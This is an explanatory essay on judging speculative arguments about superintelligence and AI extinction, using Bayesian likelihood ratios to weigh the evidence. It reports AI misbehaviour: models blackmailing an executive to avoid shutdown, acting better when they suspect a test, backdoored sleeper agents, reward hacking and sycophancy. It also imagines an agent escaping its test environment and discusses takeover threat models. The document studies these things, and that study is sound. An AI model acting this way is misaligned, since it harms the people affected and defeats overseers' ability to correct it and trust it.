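# How to judge speculative arguments about superintelligence

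## What arguments about superintelligence claim

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but people argue, some with great confidence, about what one would do. The conclusion that gets the most attention is that it would wipe out humanity. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response soon. By contrast, Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes a common assumption of such forecasts, that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad holds that this assumption is so weakly supported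 that its falsity should be uncontroversial.

Arguments about superintelligence are speculative in that their conclusions go well beyond anything yet observed. This alone is not a fault. Nobody has seen the Sun die, but astronomers' account of how it will happen is widely accepted because the theory behind it has passed tests on many other stars. Much of the dispute about superintelligence is over whether any existing cases can test the theories behind these arguments in the same way.

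### Where the argument came from

Good (1966), a statistician, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He was hopeful, and thought human survival depended on building the machine early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky had founded MIRI's forerunner in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but had since come to fear one. He expected a single system to improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, while Hanson expected many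 systems to advance together with the wider economy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to the general public with *Superintelligence* (2014), a *New York Times* best-seller. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the book argues that true AI might pose a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

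The thesis of that book is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The book gives no date, and MIRI grants that safe methods probably exist in principle but argues that nobody is close to having them. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, accepts that the danger is serious but finds the thesis unproven, because nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would win, or what will happen in the years before superintelligence. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also worries about superintelligence, but objects that the book's certainty depends on a sudden leap in AI ability, for which it gives little argument. Other critics say that nobody could test the thesis.

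### Three strengths of superintelligence

"Superintelligence" can refer to machines of very different ability. At the weak end, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, takes "superhuman" systems to be "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". Such a machine would be modestly better at mathematics or strategy than the best human.

Bostrom's notion is much stronger. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) describes an intellect that is "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. His 2014 book describes greatly exceeding human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* notes that this excludes a chess program, however good. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can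 do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community".

The word "superintelligence" without a qualifier usually means this middle strength, which still leaves a wide range. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind something smarter than all of humanity put together. MIRI offers a floor: a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, and so get through about two hundred years of thinking each week. Thorstad quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. (Bostrom has a separate term, "weak superintelligence", for a mind with ordinary human abilities that merely runs much faster. That is a claim about speed and should not be confused with Grace's slightly better machine.)

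*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines superintelligence in the strongest sense, as an agent with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily much computing power and memory, that still has to obey the laws of physics. Heninger and Johnson do not predict that anyone will build such an agent. They chose this definition because they wanted to find the limits of superintelligence, and any limit on this agent also applies to less capable ones.

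If even unlimited intelligence cannot do something, no AI can, and if a machine slightly better than a human could seize control of a country, a far better one could too. Neither inference works in reverse. A pessimist's argument is therefore most secure when it holds for the weakest machine, and a sceptic's when it holds for the strongest. Both sides often argue from the opposite case. Pessimists show that a nearly all-powerful agent would be dangerous, and sceptics show that a slightly clever one could be contained. Both are easy to show, but we can infer little from either result about the machines in between.

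### The case for catastrophe, premise by premise

Grace and MIRI divide the standard argument slightly differently, but both versions reduce to four premises. In the table, "extrapolated" means someone has extended a pattern in present systems to future ones. "Assumed" means nobody has observed what is claimed and no measured trend points to it, though there may be a theoretical argument for it.

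| | Premise | Strength it needs | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone will build AI systems more capable than any human. | Somewhat better than the best humans | Extrapolated |
| 2 | These systems will pursue goals, and the goals will differ from those their developers intended. | None in particular | Observed in part, in weaker systems; extrapolated to stronger ones |
| 3 | They will be able to get their way against human opposition. | Vastly better, or very many systems that are somewhat better | Assumed |
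| 4 | A world that suits their goals will be disastrous for humans. | Vastly better, if the disaster is to be extinction | Assumed |

If all four hold, catastrophe follows.

The case for premise 1 starts from narrow fields in which AI has overtaken people. MIRI's example is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. The claim that AI will outperform people at nearly everything is an extrapolation from Go and similar cases, where superhuman performance has been observed. Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies are trying to build such systems and expect to profit, that AI could take over the work of AI research, and that no law of physics makes the human brain the upper limit on intelligence. Collier points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot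 and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. This is evidence against a sudden arrival of superintelligence, but it gives little reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive.

Premise 2 makes two claims. The first is that the systems will have goals. In MIRI's usage, an AI has a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, as the chess program Stockfish does on its board. This requires no feelings or desires. MIRI thinks that anything able to complete long and difficult tasks must behave this way. Grace is less sure, because a system can push toward an outcome in many familiar situations without searching for every possible way to bring it about. She imagines a machine that tidies a house using a vast set of reflexes and never looks for new ways to tidy it.

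The other claim is that the goals will be the wrong ones, which makes the system *misaligned*. There is some evidence on this from existing models. Early in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in a persona known as Sydney, sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment (2024), researchers trained a model on secret instructions, which it kept hidden during evaluation. This shows that a model can conceal a goal someone has planted, but not that models acquire hidden goals unprompted. Collier notes that developers have since made behaviour like Sydney's very rare, though she agrees with MIRI that the same techniques may fail on more capable systems. Grace argues that no training will be perfect, so the remaining question is how close to human values an AI has to come, and nobody knows the answer.

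The strength of the machine matters most for premise 3. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position to that of an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army. The comparison at least makes sense if the machine is like MIRI's sped-up nation of scientists, but it looks wrong if the machine is like Grace's. She points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them, so we should not expect one entity somewhat cleverer than him to out-invent a society. She allows that a large population of such machines might. Nobody has watched an AI compete with a whole society. The closest recorded case is a board game, where the rules give both players the same pieces.

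Premise 4 is separate from premise 2 because goals can differ without disaster. People's values already differ, and Grace argues that if an AI's values fell within the human range, most people would be no worse off under its rule than under the rule of other humans. MIRI replies on theoretical grounds that more resources and control help with almost any goal, that humans live on air, water and sunlight that an AI could put to other uses, and that humans might build a rival. On this view, the outcome can be predicted without knowing the AI's goal. Collier reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but less agreement that human extinction would follow.

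The argument most often goes wrong because the premises in the table are most believable for machines of different strengths. Premise 1 is most believable for a machine slightly better than the best humans, and premise 3 for one that is vastly better. Anyone who defends premise 1 with the weaker machine and premise 3 with the stronger one needs an extra premise, that the weaker machine leads to the stronger one before people can respond. Good's intelligence explosion would supply it. Collier thinks MIRI's certainty still depends on something like that explosion, but Yudkowsky denies this. MIRI does have a second way to support the extra premise, which Bostrom had already sketched in 1998. Computers are fast and easy to copy, so an AI that only equalled good scientists could soon be running as a great many copies, all thinking very quickly. This assumes much less than an explosion, but it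 still has to be argued for, and short statements of the case tend to leave it out.

### Distance in years and distance in capability

Arguments about superintelligence are long-horizon arguments, meaning that they concern a world far from the present in years or in capability. The gap in capability could be just as large even if superintelligence were only a few years away.

Some arguments forecast when superintelligence will arrive. In 1998 Bostrom outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, and in 2008 he clarified that he put the chance of it arriving by 2033 below 50%. In a 2025 statement, MIRI did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said that a wait of two decades would be moderately surprising. Anyone who accepts the shorter timelines can set aside some of the usual problems of long-range prediction,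 because there is less time for wars, inventions and changes of government to affect the outcome.

Fast progress would not narrow the gap in ability between the systems researchers can examine today and one that could defeat humanity, but it would leave less time to study the systems in between. Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on this gap in ability. They argue that an AI people can test without risk of death operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, much as a spacecraft tested only on Earth has yet to meet the conditions near Mars. Kraus replies that they never make clear why the two regimes should be so sharply divided. If ability grows in small steps, each generation of AI is close to the one before, and lessons from one may carry over to the next even though the total change is large. A commenter on LessWrong, responding to *The Problem*, guessed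 that three years of near-human systems before anything obviously superintelligent would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, and added that the period would be very hard to model.

So a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, whether in two years or a century, neither supports nor disproves premises 2, 3 or 4. A forecast of two years does make the question more urgent.

### Credence, prior and likelihood ratio

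Much of the later dispute uses terms from probability. A *credence* is how strongly someone believes a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A *prior* is the credence someone has before seeing a given piece of evidence. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of that evidence by how many times more probable it is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

Suppose that someone comes home in the evening, presses the switch, and the lamp stays dark. Either the bulb has died or the power is out. Bulbs die more often, so she starts with a credence of 0.9 in the bulb and 0.1 in the power cut, which makes the odds on a power cut 1 to 9. Then she notices that the refrigerator is silent. In a power cut it would certainly be silent, but a working refrigerator is silent perhaps two thirds of the time anyway. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5. The rule for combining the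 two is

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and it gives 1.5 to 9, a credence of about 0.14. The silence has hardly moved her. Next she looks out of the window and sees that the whole street is dark. She would expect that nine times in ten if the power were out, and perhaps one time in twenty otherwise, a ratio of 18. The odds become 3 to 1 in favour of a power cut, and her credence rises to 0.75.

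Evidence that fits a hypothesis perfectly can therefore be nearly worthless if it fits the rival hypothesis almost as well. For example, MIRI cites Sydney's behaviour as a sign that training shapes only the surface of an AI. We would expect such an outburst if good goals were very hard to instil, but we would expect roughly the same from a hurried early product if good goals were fairly easy to instil. The likelihood ratio is above 1, but probably not by much.

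The credibility of a claim depends as much on its prior probability as on the evidence for it. When Thorstad calls rapid, sustained growth in machine intelligence an "extraordinary" claim, he means that it has a low prior and that only evidence with a high likelihood ratio could make it credible. MIRI warns against treating good and bad outcomes as equally likely just because the details can't be predicted. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but its chance of winning is nowhere near one half. Neither point establishes what the prior for catastrophe should be, but it should not be exactly zero, because no likelihood ratio could then raise it. According to Gizmodo, Good assigned a small positive probability to the existence of God for this reason, so that he could still learn from new evidence.

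## Whether the case for catastrophe makes testable predictions

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares think that nothing observed before a catastrophe could count against their thesis. The founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, make this complaint most fully. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the case for catastrophe is untestable, which they consider a worse fault than being mistaken.

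### The charge

Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is partly about current training techniques, which companies have already used on models that millions of people talk to every day. If the techniques give an AI the wrong goals, the existing models ought to show some sign of it. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also predicts something about earlier and weaker systems, and they call a theory that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

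They searched the book for such predictions and found almost none. The chapter on why AIs will be misaligned includes a fictional dialogue between two aliens, about 800 words long, and more than 1,400 words about an invented company and its AI, "Mink", but almost no research on real models. Real models regularly encounter situations that were absent from their training data, and people keep giving them new tools, yet they are rarely caught plotting to kill everyone.

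Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies trained these models over and over until they sounded friendly, so their friendly talk is weak evidence about what goes on inside them. Many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and most of those goals would have terrible results if the AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would lead us to conclude that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is a poisoner. Perhaps most conceivable motives for sharing cookies are not generous, but without some specific sign of murderous intent, the poisoning theory is still implausible.

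The cookie example shows that the mere possibility of a hidden motive is no evidence for one. It does less to show that friendly talk is evidence of friendliness. Our trust in the coworker comes mostly from the prior, since we have met thousands of coworkers and almost none were poisoners. We have no such record for advanced AI, which, unlike the coworker, is trained until it reliably sounds friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that friendly talk has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But then it leaves the credence in catastrophe about where it was, and they need another reason why that credence should be high.

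Finally, Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's track record. Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of AI long before language models existed, but Barnett and colleagues complain that he and Soares did not foresee these models or predict that AI with such command of language would be so easy to make friendly. When the models arrived, Yudkowsky and Soares maintained that their theory had been compatible with them all along. Barnett and colleagues compare this to theology, by which they mean long chains of abstract reasoning about ideal, all-powerful beings that conclude the world will end.

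### Six lines of evidence for "alien drives"

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence, in an online supplement to the book. They list six kinds of behaviour that they think show AIs steering "in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness":

1. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote self-copying malicious programs and left messages for itself.
2. Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
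3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
4. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
6. Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this behaviour is what we should see if AIs have alien drives, and quite unlike what we should see if it were easy to make them nice. Barnett and colleagues think every item on the same list fits "human drives" better than alien ones, because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare.

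The blogger S.K., who answered the essay paragraph by paragraph on LessWrong, offers two behaviours that are harder to call human. GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Claude models in conversation with each other drifted into a state known as "spiritual bliss". Nobody has a good explanation for either. S.K. also doubts that human drives in an AI should reassure us much, since making such an AI safe might be no easier than keeping the Germans of the 1930s from Nazism. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett and colleagues' essay also appeared, argues similarly that a single human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, because he would want things that the rest of us don't.

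The "human drives" theory is also hard to test. Language models learn from human writing, so almost any harm they do will have some human precedent. If blackmail, flattery and praise of Hitler all confirm the theory, it is hard to think of a misdeed that would refute it. Whether the goals are alien or human also matters less to the standard argument, because Premise 2 requires only goals that developers did not intend, and no developer intended any of the six. It matters more whether developers can remove such faults for good or only hide them.

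The third item, cheating, deserves less weight than it usually gets. Another reader on the forum pointed out that researchers had seen AIs satisfy the letter of a task and miss its purpose before MIRI existed, though some people credit MIRI with predicting this. In a 1998 paper, researchers rewarded an AI for riding a simulated bicycle toward a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point and kept collecting the reward. In 2004 a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track learned to drive back and forth along one straight stretch. Optimists and pessimists about AI both knew of this behaviour, now called *reward hacking*, so finding more of it is weak evidence for either view.

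Barnett and colleagues dismiss what models do under "jailbreaks", prompts that people design to break a model's rules, because nobody should expect a superintelligence to operate among inputs chosen to trip it up. S.K. replies that nobody was jailbreaking Grok in the Grok episode. As S.K. tells it, an xAI employee trying to steer the model away from left-wing answers had added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. If that account is right, a small and fairly innocent change to the instructions made Grok behave much worse, which at least suggests that developers don't know what their instructions will do.

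S.K. also mentions a finding that helps the other side. In tests of how readily chatbots feed users' delusions, the Chinese model Kimi K2 did best, and its developers had not trained it on flattering people. That suggests sycophancy depends on particular training choices, which a company can change. (In one of these tests Kimi K2 graded its own answers, so the result needs some caution.)

### Trouble that appears only above a threshold

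Critics charge that the case for catastrophe makes no testable predictions. The most common reply is that it predicts good behaviour for now, and dangerous behaviour only once an AI is capable enough to benefit from it. S.K. notes that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that tried would gain nothing. A forum commenter adds that if a person can already think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a cleverer AI will think of it too.

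Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, holds an extreme version of this position. He was answering the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6% and thinks present models are nice and friendly. Harms thinks no existing AI is aligned, and that they mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. Even if they passed every test, he would not believe them aligned, because human values are complex and easy to get slightly wrong. Bentham's Bulldog conceded in private that early misbehaving chatbots such as Sydney had not really been nice and just did little on their own initiative.

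A theory can reasonably include a threshold. Watching a thousand cars cross a bridge tells us little about whether it can hold a forty-tonne lorry. But an engineer can estimate the load the bridge will bear, and a threshold set in advance can be tested. Suppose someone gives 50% credence to the view that AIs will turn openly hostile at some level of capability, and thinks this is equally likely to happen at each of the next five generations of models. If three generations pass without open hostility, only two of the five possibilities remain. The odds fall from 1:1 to 0.4:1, and the credence from 50% to about 29%. Barnett and colleagues object to the habit of instead moving the threshold up after each such generation, which means never having to lower one's credence.

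Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the word "openly" in that example. They expect a capable AI to hide its goals until it can win, so three quiet generations would be much weaker evidence. Their position is consistent, and it can still be tested. Weak models should misbehave clumsily and visibly. Stronger models should behave better in tests they recognise as tests, but improve less in tests they don't recognise. If models instead behaved equally well in both kinds of test as they grew more capable, that would count against hidden hostility, long before anyone had built a superintelligence.

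### Predicting the end without the middle

Barnett had made a shorter version of the charge in May 2024, in a comment on MIRI's post (2024) explaining its new communications strategy. He wrote that anyone whose understanding of AI supports great confidence in doom should be able to use that understanding to predict something new about the years before doom. According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answers this sort of complaint by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way, which Barnett called a cop-out.

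His opponents easily found cases where we can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Nobody can predict Stockfish's next chess move, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human. Chemists often know the stable end state of a reaction but can barely observe the unstable stages in between. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, we can't say when it will decay, but we can be almost certain that it will decay within an hour.

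Barnett accepts the chemistry example because chemists have strong evidence and good theory for where reactions settle, but he has seen nothing comparable for AI. He finds the chess comparison too vague to assess. It assumes a two-player contest between humanity and AI in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and it leaves "winning" undefined outside chess.

Another commenter gave what seems to be the best answer, which is that knowing the end usually lets us predict something about the middle, though not everything. Climate scientists who forecast the year 2100 also forecast 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will be next month, even if she doesn't know its colour. The example of the radioactive atom in fact supports this commenter, because the theory that predicts decay within the hour also predicts that half the atoms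 in a large sample will have decayed after the first minute, which physicists can check by counting.

How much this matters depends on what a person claims. One participant was nervous on the grounds that intelligence is physically possible, human brains are probably not the upper limit, and the world can be changed far more than people have managed so far. Barnett did not dispute this. He objected to people who put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless AI development stops worldwide, but who could not point to any predictions they had made about what would happen before then.

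### Whether two rivals can be equally unfalsifiable

In the same discussion, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who shares many of MIRI's worries in a milder form, objected to the word "unfalsifiable". He thinks a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to another theory that predicts the same observations. So if pessimists and optimists predict the same observations up to the point of no return, their theories are equally unfalsifiable. Kokotajlo thinks this is bad luck for humanity, but no reason to prefer either view.

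Martin Randall disagreed, using the example of the claims "Jesus will return" and "Jesus will not return." If Jesus returned tomorrow, the second claim would be refuted at once, but no number of days without his return would refute the first. Kokotajlo replied that anyone who believes Jesus will return must give some small probability to his returning tomorrow, so each day he doesn't is slight evidence against the belief, and enough of those days would amount to a refutation.

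That answer doesn't quite address Randall's further point that a theory permitting many outcomes is harder to prove wrong than one permitting few. He drew a list of predictions from MIRI's first blog post, published in 2007: an AI can make money, an AI can be charismatic, and an AI can prove a famous unsolved theorem. He thought they had held up very well. But even if every chatbot in 2025 had been dull, the claim that an AI *can* be charismatic would not have been refuted.

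Each is partly right. If two theories predict the same observations, those observations shouldn't change the prior probability of either, and a theory isn't false just because it is unfalsifiable. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* gives the example of atomic theory, which was speculation without significant evidence until chemists and physicists found support for it in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, even though atoms had existed all along. But Randall is right that a theory deserves credit only if it makes predictions that could fail. People who remain at their priors should then defend them, and the two camps have very different priors. Barnett starts with a low probability of catastrophe because technology has a good record, while Kokotajlo puts the chance of extinction or something comparably bad above 50%.

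Kokotajlo thinks falsifiability is useful for judging people, because good forecasters look for bets while fortune-tellers avoid saying anything that could turn out wrong. He rates MIRI above the average intellectual on this measure but below some others who worry about AI. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's own views unfalsifiable, since Kokotajlo has published detailed forecasts.

Another commenter pointed out that MIRI's researchers seem to have grown more confident of doom over the years. If evidence caused this, they must have observed something more probable under their theory than under its rivals, and the opposite observation would have had to make them less confident. The theory would then have been testable all along. But people can also learn without observing anything, as a mathematician does by proving a theorem. Harms instead attributes the pessimism at MIRI to years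 of looking for solutions and finding none. That failure is an observation, and it favours the view that the problem is hard. How strongly it does so depends on how many people were looking and how likely they were to succeed, and for much of that time the field was tiny and had no language models to study.

### A failed argument and a false conclusion

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that the book presents no good evidence, its thesis could still be true. Harms writes that if the evidence for an idea is inconclusive, the problem lies with the evidence and not with the idea.

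He gave an example in the discussion that followed. Suppose that before the telescope was invented, somebody used a convoluted philosophical argument to defend a wild idea to which you had given a credence of 1%. The argument fails to convince you, so your credence stays near 1%. You don't believe the idea because your prior is low, and the bad argument is no reason to lower your credence further. One reader objected that a whole book by the leading expert is different, because an expert would surely have included the best arguments. If those were poor, the thesis would begin to look poor too.

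The reader has a point, and a likelihood ratio measures how strong it is. To use invented numbers, the thesis's ablest defenders might have a 40% chance of finding a convincing case for it by now if it were true, and a 10% chance of producing one if it were false. Their failure would then have a probability of 60% if the thesis were true and 90% if it were false, a ratio of 2/3, which lowers a credence of 10% to about 7%. This counts against the thesis without refuting it, and the effect shrinks to almost nothing if, as MIRI believes, good evidence would be scarce even if the thesis were true. Harms accepts the general principle, and says it would be fair to criticise a doomer who had predicted that every AI of Claude's size would be an obvious sociopath.

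### What a case of misbehaviour is worth

To weigh the evidence, we need two specific hypotheses to compare. The first, *deep misalignment*, is that today's training methods leave an AI with goals its developers did not intend, and further training mostly teaches it to hide those goals or express them differently. The second, *fixable flaws*, is that training gets an AI's goals roughly right, with faults that developers can find and correct. These do not cover every possibility, and someone could believe in deep misalignment without expecting extinction.

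Now suppose researchers catch a model in an act of deception. Deep misalignment makes this very likely, say 0.9. As with Sydney's outbursts, fixable flaws would lead us to expect some of it too, say 0.6. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. For someone who starts with a 10% credence in deep misalignment,

new odds = (1 to 9) × 1.5 = 1.5 to 9

which is a credence of about 14%. This is why two intelligent people can read the same alarming news story and come away almost exactly as far apart as before.

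We can't simply multiply the ratios for the six items on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, because the items are not independent. They come from a handful of companies that use similar methods on similar text, and whatever made one model flatter its users probably helps explain why others fed users' delusions. Once we have seen two or three of the items, the rest are less surprising on either hypothesis. Six independent items with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 11, and would take the same person from 10% to 56%. The combined ratio for these six is well below 11, though nobody can say by how much.

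We can use the same numbers to work out how strongly good behaviour counts against deep misalignment. If the probability of finding deception is 0.9 with deep misalignment and 0.6 without it, the probabilities of finding none after a proper search are 0.1 and 0.4. That ratio of 1/4 would lower the 10% to under 3%. Anyone who counts misbehaviour as evidence for deep misalignment must, to be consistent, count its absence as evidence against it. Harms would not believe the models aligned even if everything seemed fine. This could be quite reasonable, since someone who starts at 90% should still be at 69% after the same clean result, but the result should make him less confident that the models are misaligned.

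A ratio of 1.5 is weak because both hypotheses predict misbehaviour. We would learn more from what happens after developers try to correct it. If flaws are fixable, a correction made in one setting should carry over to settings that the training never touched, and should hold even when the model detects no signs of being observed. If misalignment is deep, the fault should return in a new form, or disappear only where the model detects signs of a test. Examining the model's internal computation would be more direct, but researchers can't yet do this well enough to settle the question.

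### Experiments on deception and self-preservation

The second item on the list comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. Blackmail practically disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict with the model's assigned goal, so the models were not simply blackmailing anyone whose secrets they came across.

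Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had ruled out most of the less harmful options and left the compromising email where the model would find it. A model trained on thrillers would have learned that blackmail often follows such a setup. Deep misalignment predicts blackmail here, but so does the more mundane hypothesis that the model was continuing the story it was given.

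A further result looks more informative. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real situation, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. We would expect this pattern from a system that behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. But this is only a correlation, because the model reached these conclusions itself, and whatever led it to one or the other may also have affected whether it blackmailed.

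Summerfield and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that much research on AI "scheming" repeats the mistakes of the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers taught apes to sign and announced that they had learned language. Those claims relied heavily on striking anecdotes, and later analysis suggested that the apes were often copying or responding to their trainers. In their view, researchers studying scheming similarly report a memorable transcript without saying how often such behaviour occurs, and leave out control conditions that would rule out simpler explanations. They also use words such as "wants", "pretends" or "tries to survive", as though the behaviour had already established the motive.

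The blackmail study does fairly well on part of this, because it reported rates and had a control. The language is a bigger problem, because "chose to kill a person to preserve itself" describes a motive, while the data are text that a model produced in a made-up situation. It would help to add a version in which a human character faces dismissal instead of the AI, and the model is asked to continue the story. If the character blackmailed as often as the AI did, the model's own self-preservation would explain little of the behavior. Whatever the explanation, the models could still do harm, because an AI that acts out a blackmail plot with real access to email has blackmailed someone.

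In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported on an attempt to reduce covert action, which includes withholding or distorting information that the user ought to have. They had trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against covert action before doing anything. On tests unlike those in the training, the rate of covert action fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The improvement carried over to new settings, as the fixable-flaws view predicts.

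After the training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert action became more common when the researchers reduced these remarks and less common when they increased them, so some of the improvement came from models recognising the test. The experiment would otherwise have been strong evidence that the flaws are fixable. It is still some evidence, since the training did reduce covert action, but nobody knows how much of the reduction would remain in a model that thought it was unobserved.

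### A case that nobody staged

All of these experiments are open to the objection that they were staged. Unstaged misconduct would avoid this objection. Suppose a company is testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, and the agents leave the test environment and break into an outside firm's computers. Suppose also that the only apparent aim investigators find is to learn how the test's scorer works and so get a higher score.

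Part of this could count as evidence for each hypothesis. The agents would apparently have been reward hacking, as in the 1998 bicycle example. Barnett and colleagues name reward hacking among the most plausible future risks because existing systems already show it. An agent can want a higher score without having the long-term hostility to humans that the word "doom" suggests. But these agents would have harmed a third party in a way that the people in charge had not planned for. It would also be much harder to say that a model was merely continuing a story if it had broken into a real company.

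Such a case would count most heavily against the optimism of Barnett and colleagues, who argue that models grew dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed the problems and patched them. If that trend is reliable, a serious break-in by a later model should be surprising. The case would be weaker evidence against this view if the company had caught the same tendency in its own tests and held the model back, since this is how iterative development is supposed to work.

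Any likelihood ratio here is a judgement, but about 2 in favour of deep misalignment seems defensible. It would take the person who had reached 14% to 25%. A ratio of 10 would require such an event to be very unlikely if the flaws were fixable, and it isn't, given how many agents companies now run and how strongly training rewards a high score. Later models would provide stronger evidence. If the company corrected the fault and later agents kept within their authority even where they had no reason to suspect a test, that would support the fixable-flaws view, because the result could easily have gone the other way. If agents kept exceeding their authority in ways the last correction did not cover, that would count heavily against it.

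## Analogies, scenarios and formal models as support

The behaviour of existing models is only weak evidence for catastrophe or for safety, so anyone who is nearly certain of either must have started with a strong prior. That prior needs justification too, and people on both sides take many of their reasons from analogies, scenarios and formal models.

### Evolution and the training of AI

An analogy applies a conclusion from a familiar case to an unfamiliar one. It works only if the second case shares the feature that produced the result in the first. If a drug lowers blood pressure in rats by blocking a hormone that people also have, it may well work in people. Similarities with no bearing on how the drug works don't support that conclusion.

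The main analogy in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is between evolution and *gradient descent*, the procedure that trains modern AI. A computer runs the model on an example, measures the error, and nudges each of the model's billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, in the direction that reduces the error. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection shaped humans by one criterion, how many copies of their genes they passed on.
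2. Humans mostly don't pursue that criterion. They pursue things that used to go along with it, such as sweet and fatty food, and they keep doing so when the two come apart.
3. Gradient descent shapes an AI by one criterion, its score in training.
4. So the AI will pursue things that went along with a high score, and these will come apart from what its developers wanted once it has more power.

Nobody watching early humans could have predicted our taste for ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think an advanced AI's preferences will be as hard to foresee and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

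The premises are roughly true, although companies train models in several stages with different criteria. The dispute is over which feature of evolution caused the mismatch. Barnett and colleagues think the cause was that selection is coarse and can change only the genome. The human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte, while a brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, and the genome contains nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network, where we would expect surprises. They think the way a human brain learns is a closer parallel to gradient descent. A child raised where everyone thinks lending at interest is wrong will very probably think so too.

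That example is less reassuring than it is meant to be. Medieval Europe taught that charging interest was a sin, but the Medici bank earned interest anyway by disguising it as profit on currency exchange. The teaching shaped what people said and probably what they believed, but it affected their behavior less reliably when there was money to be made.

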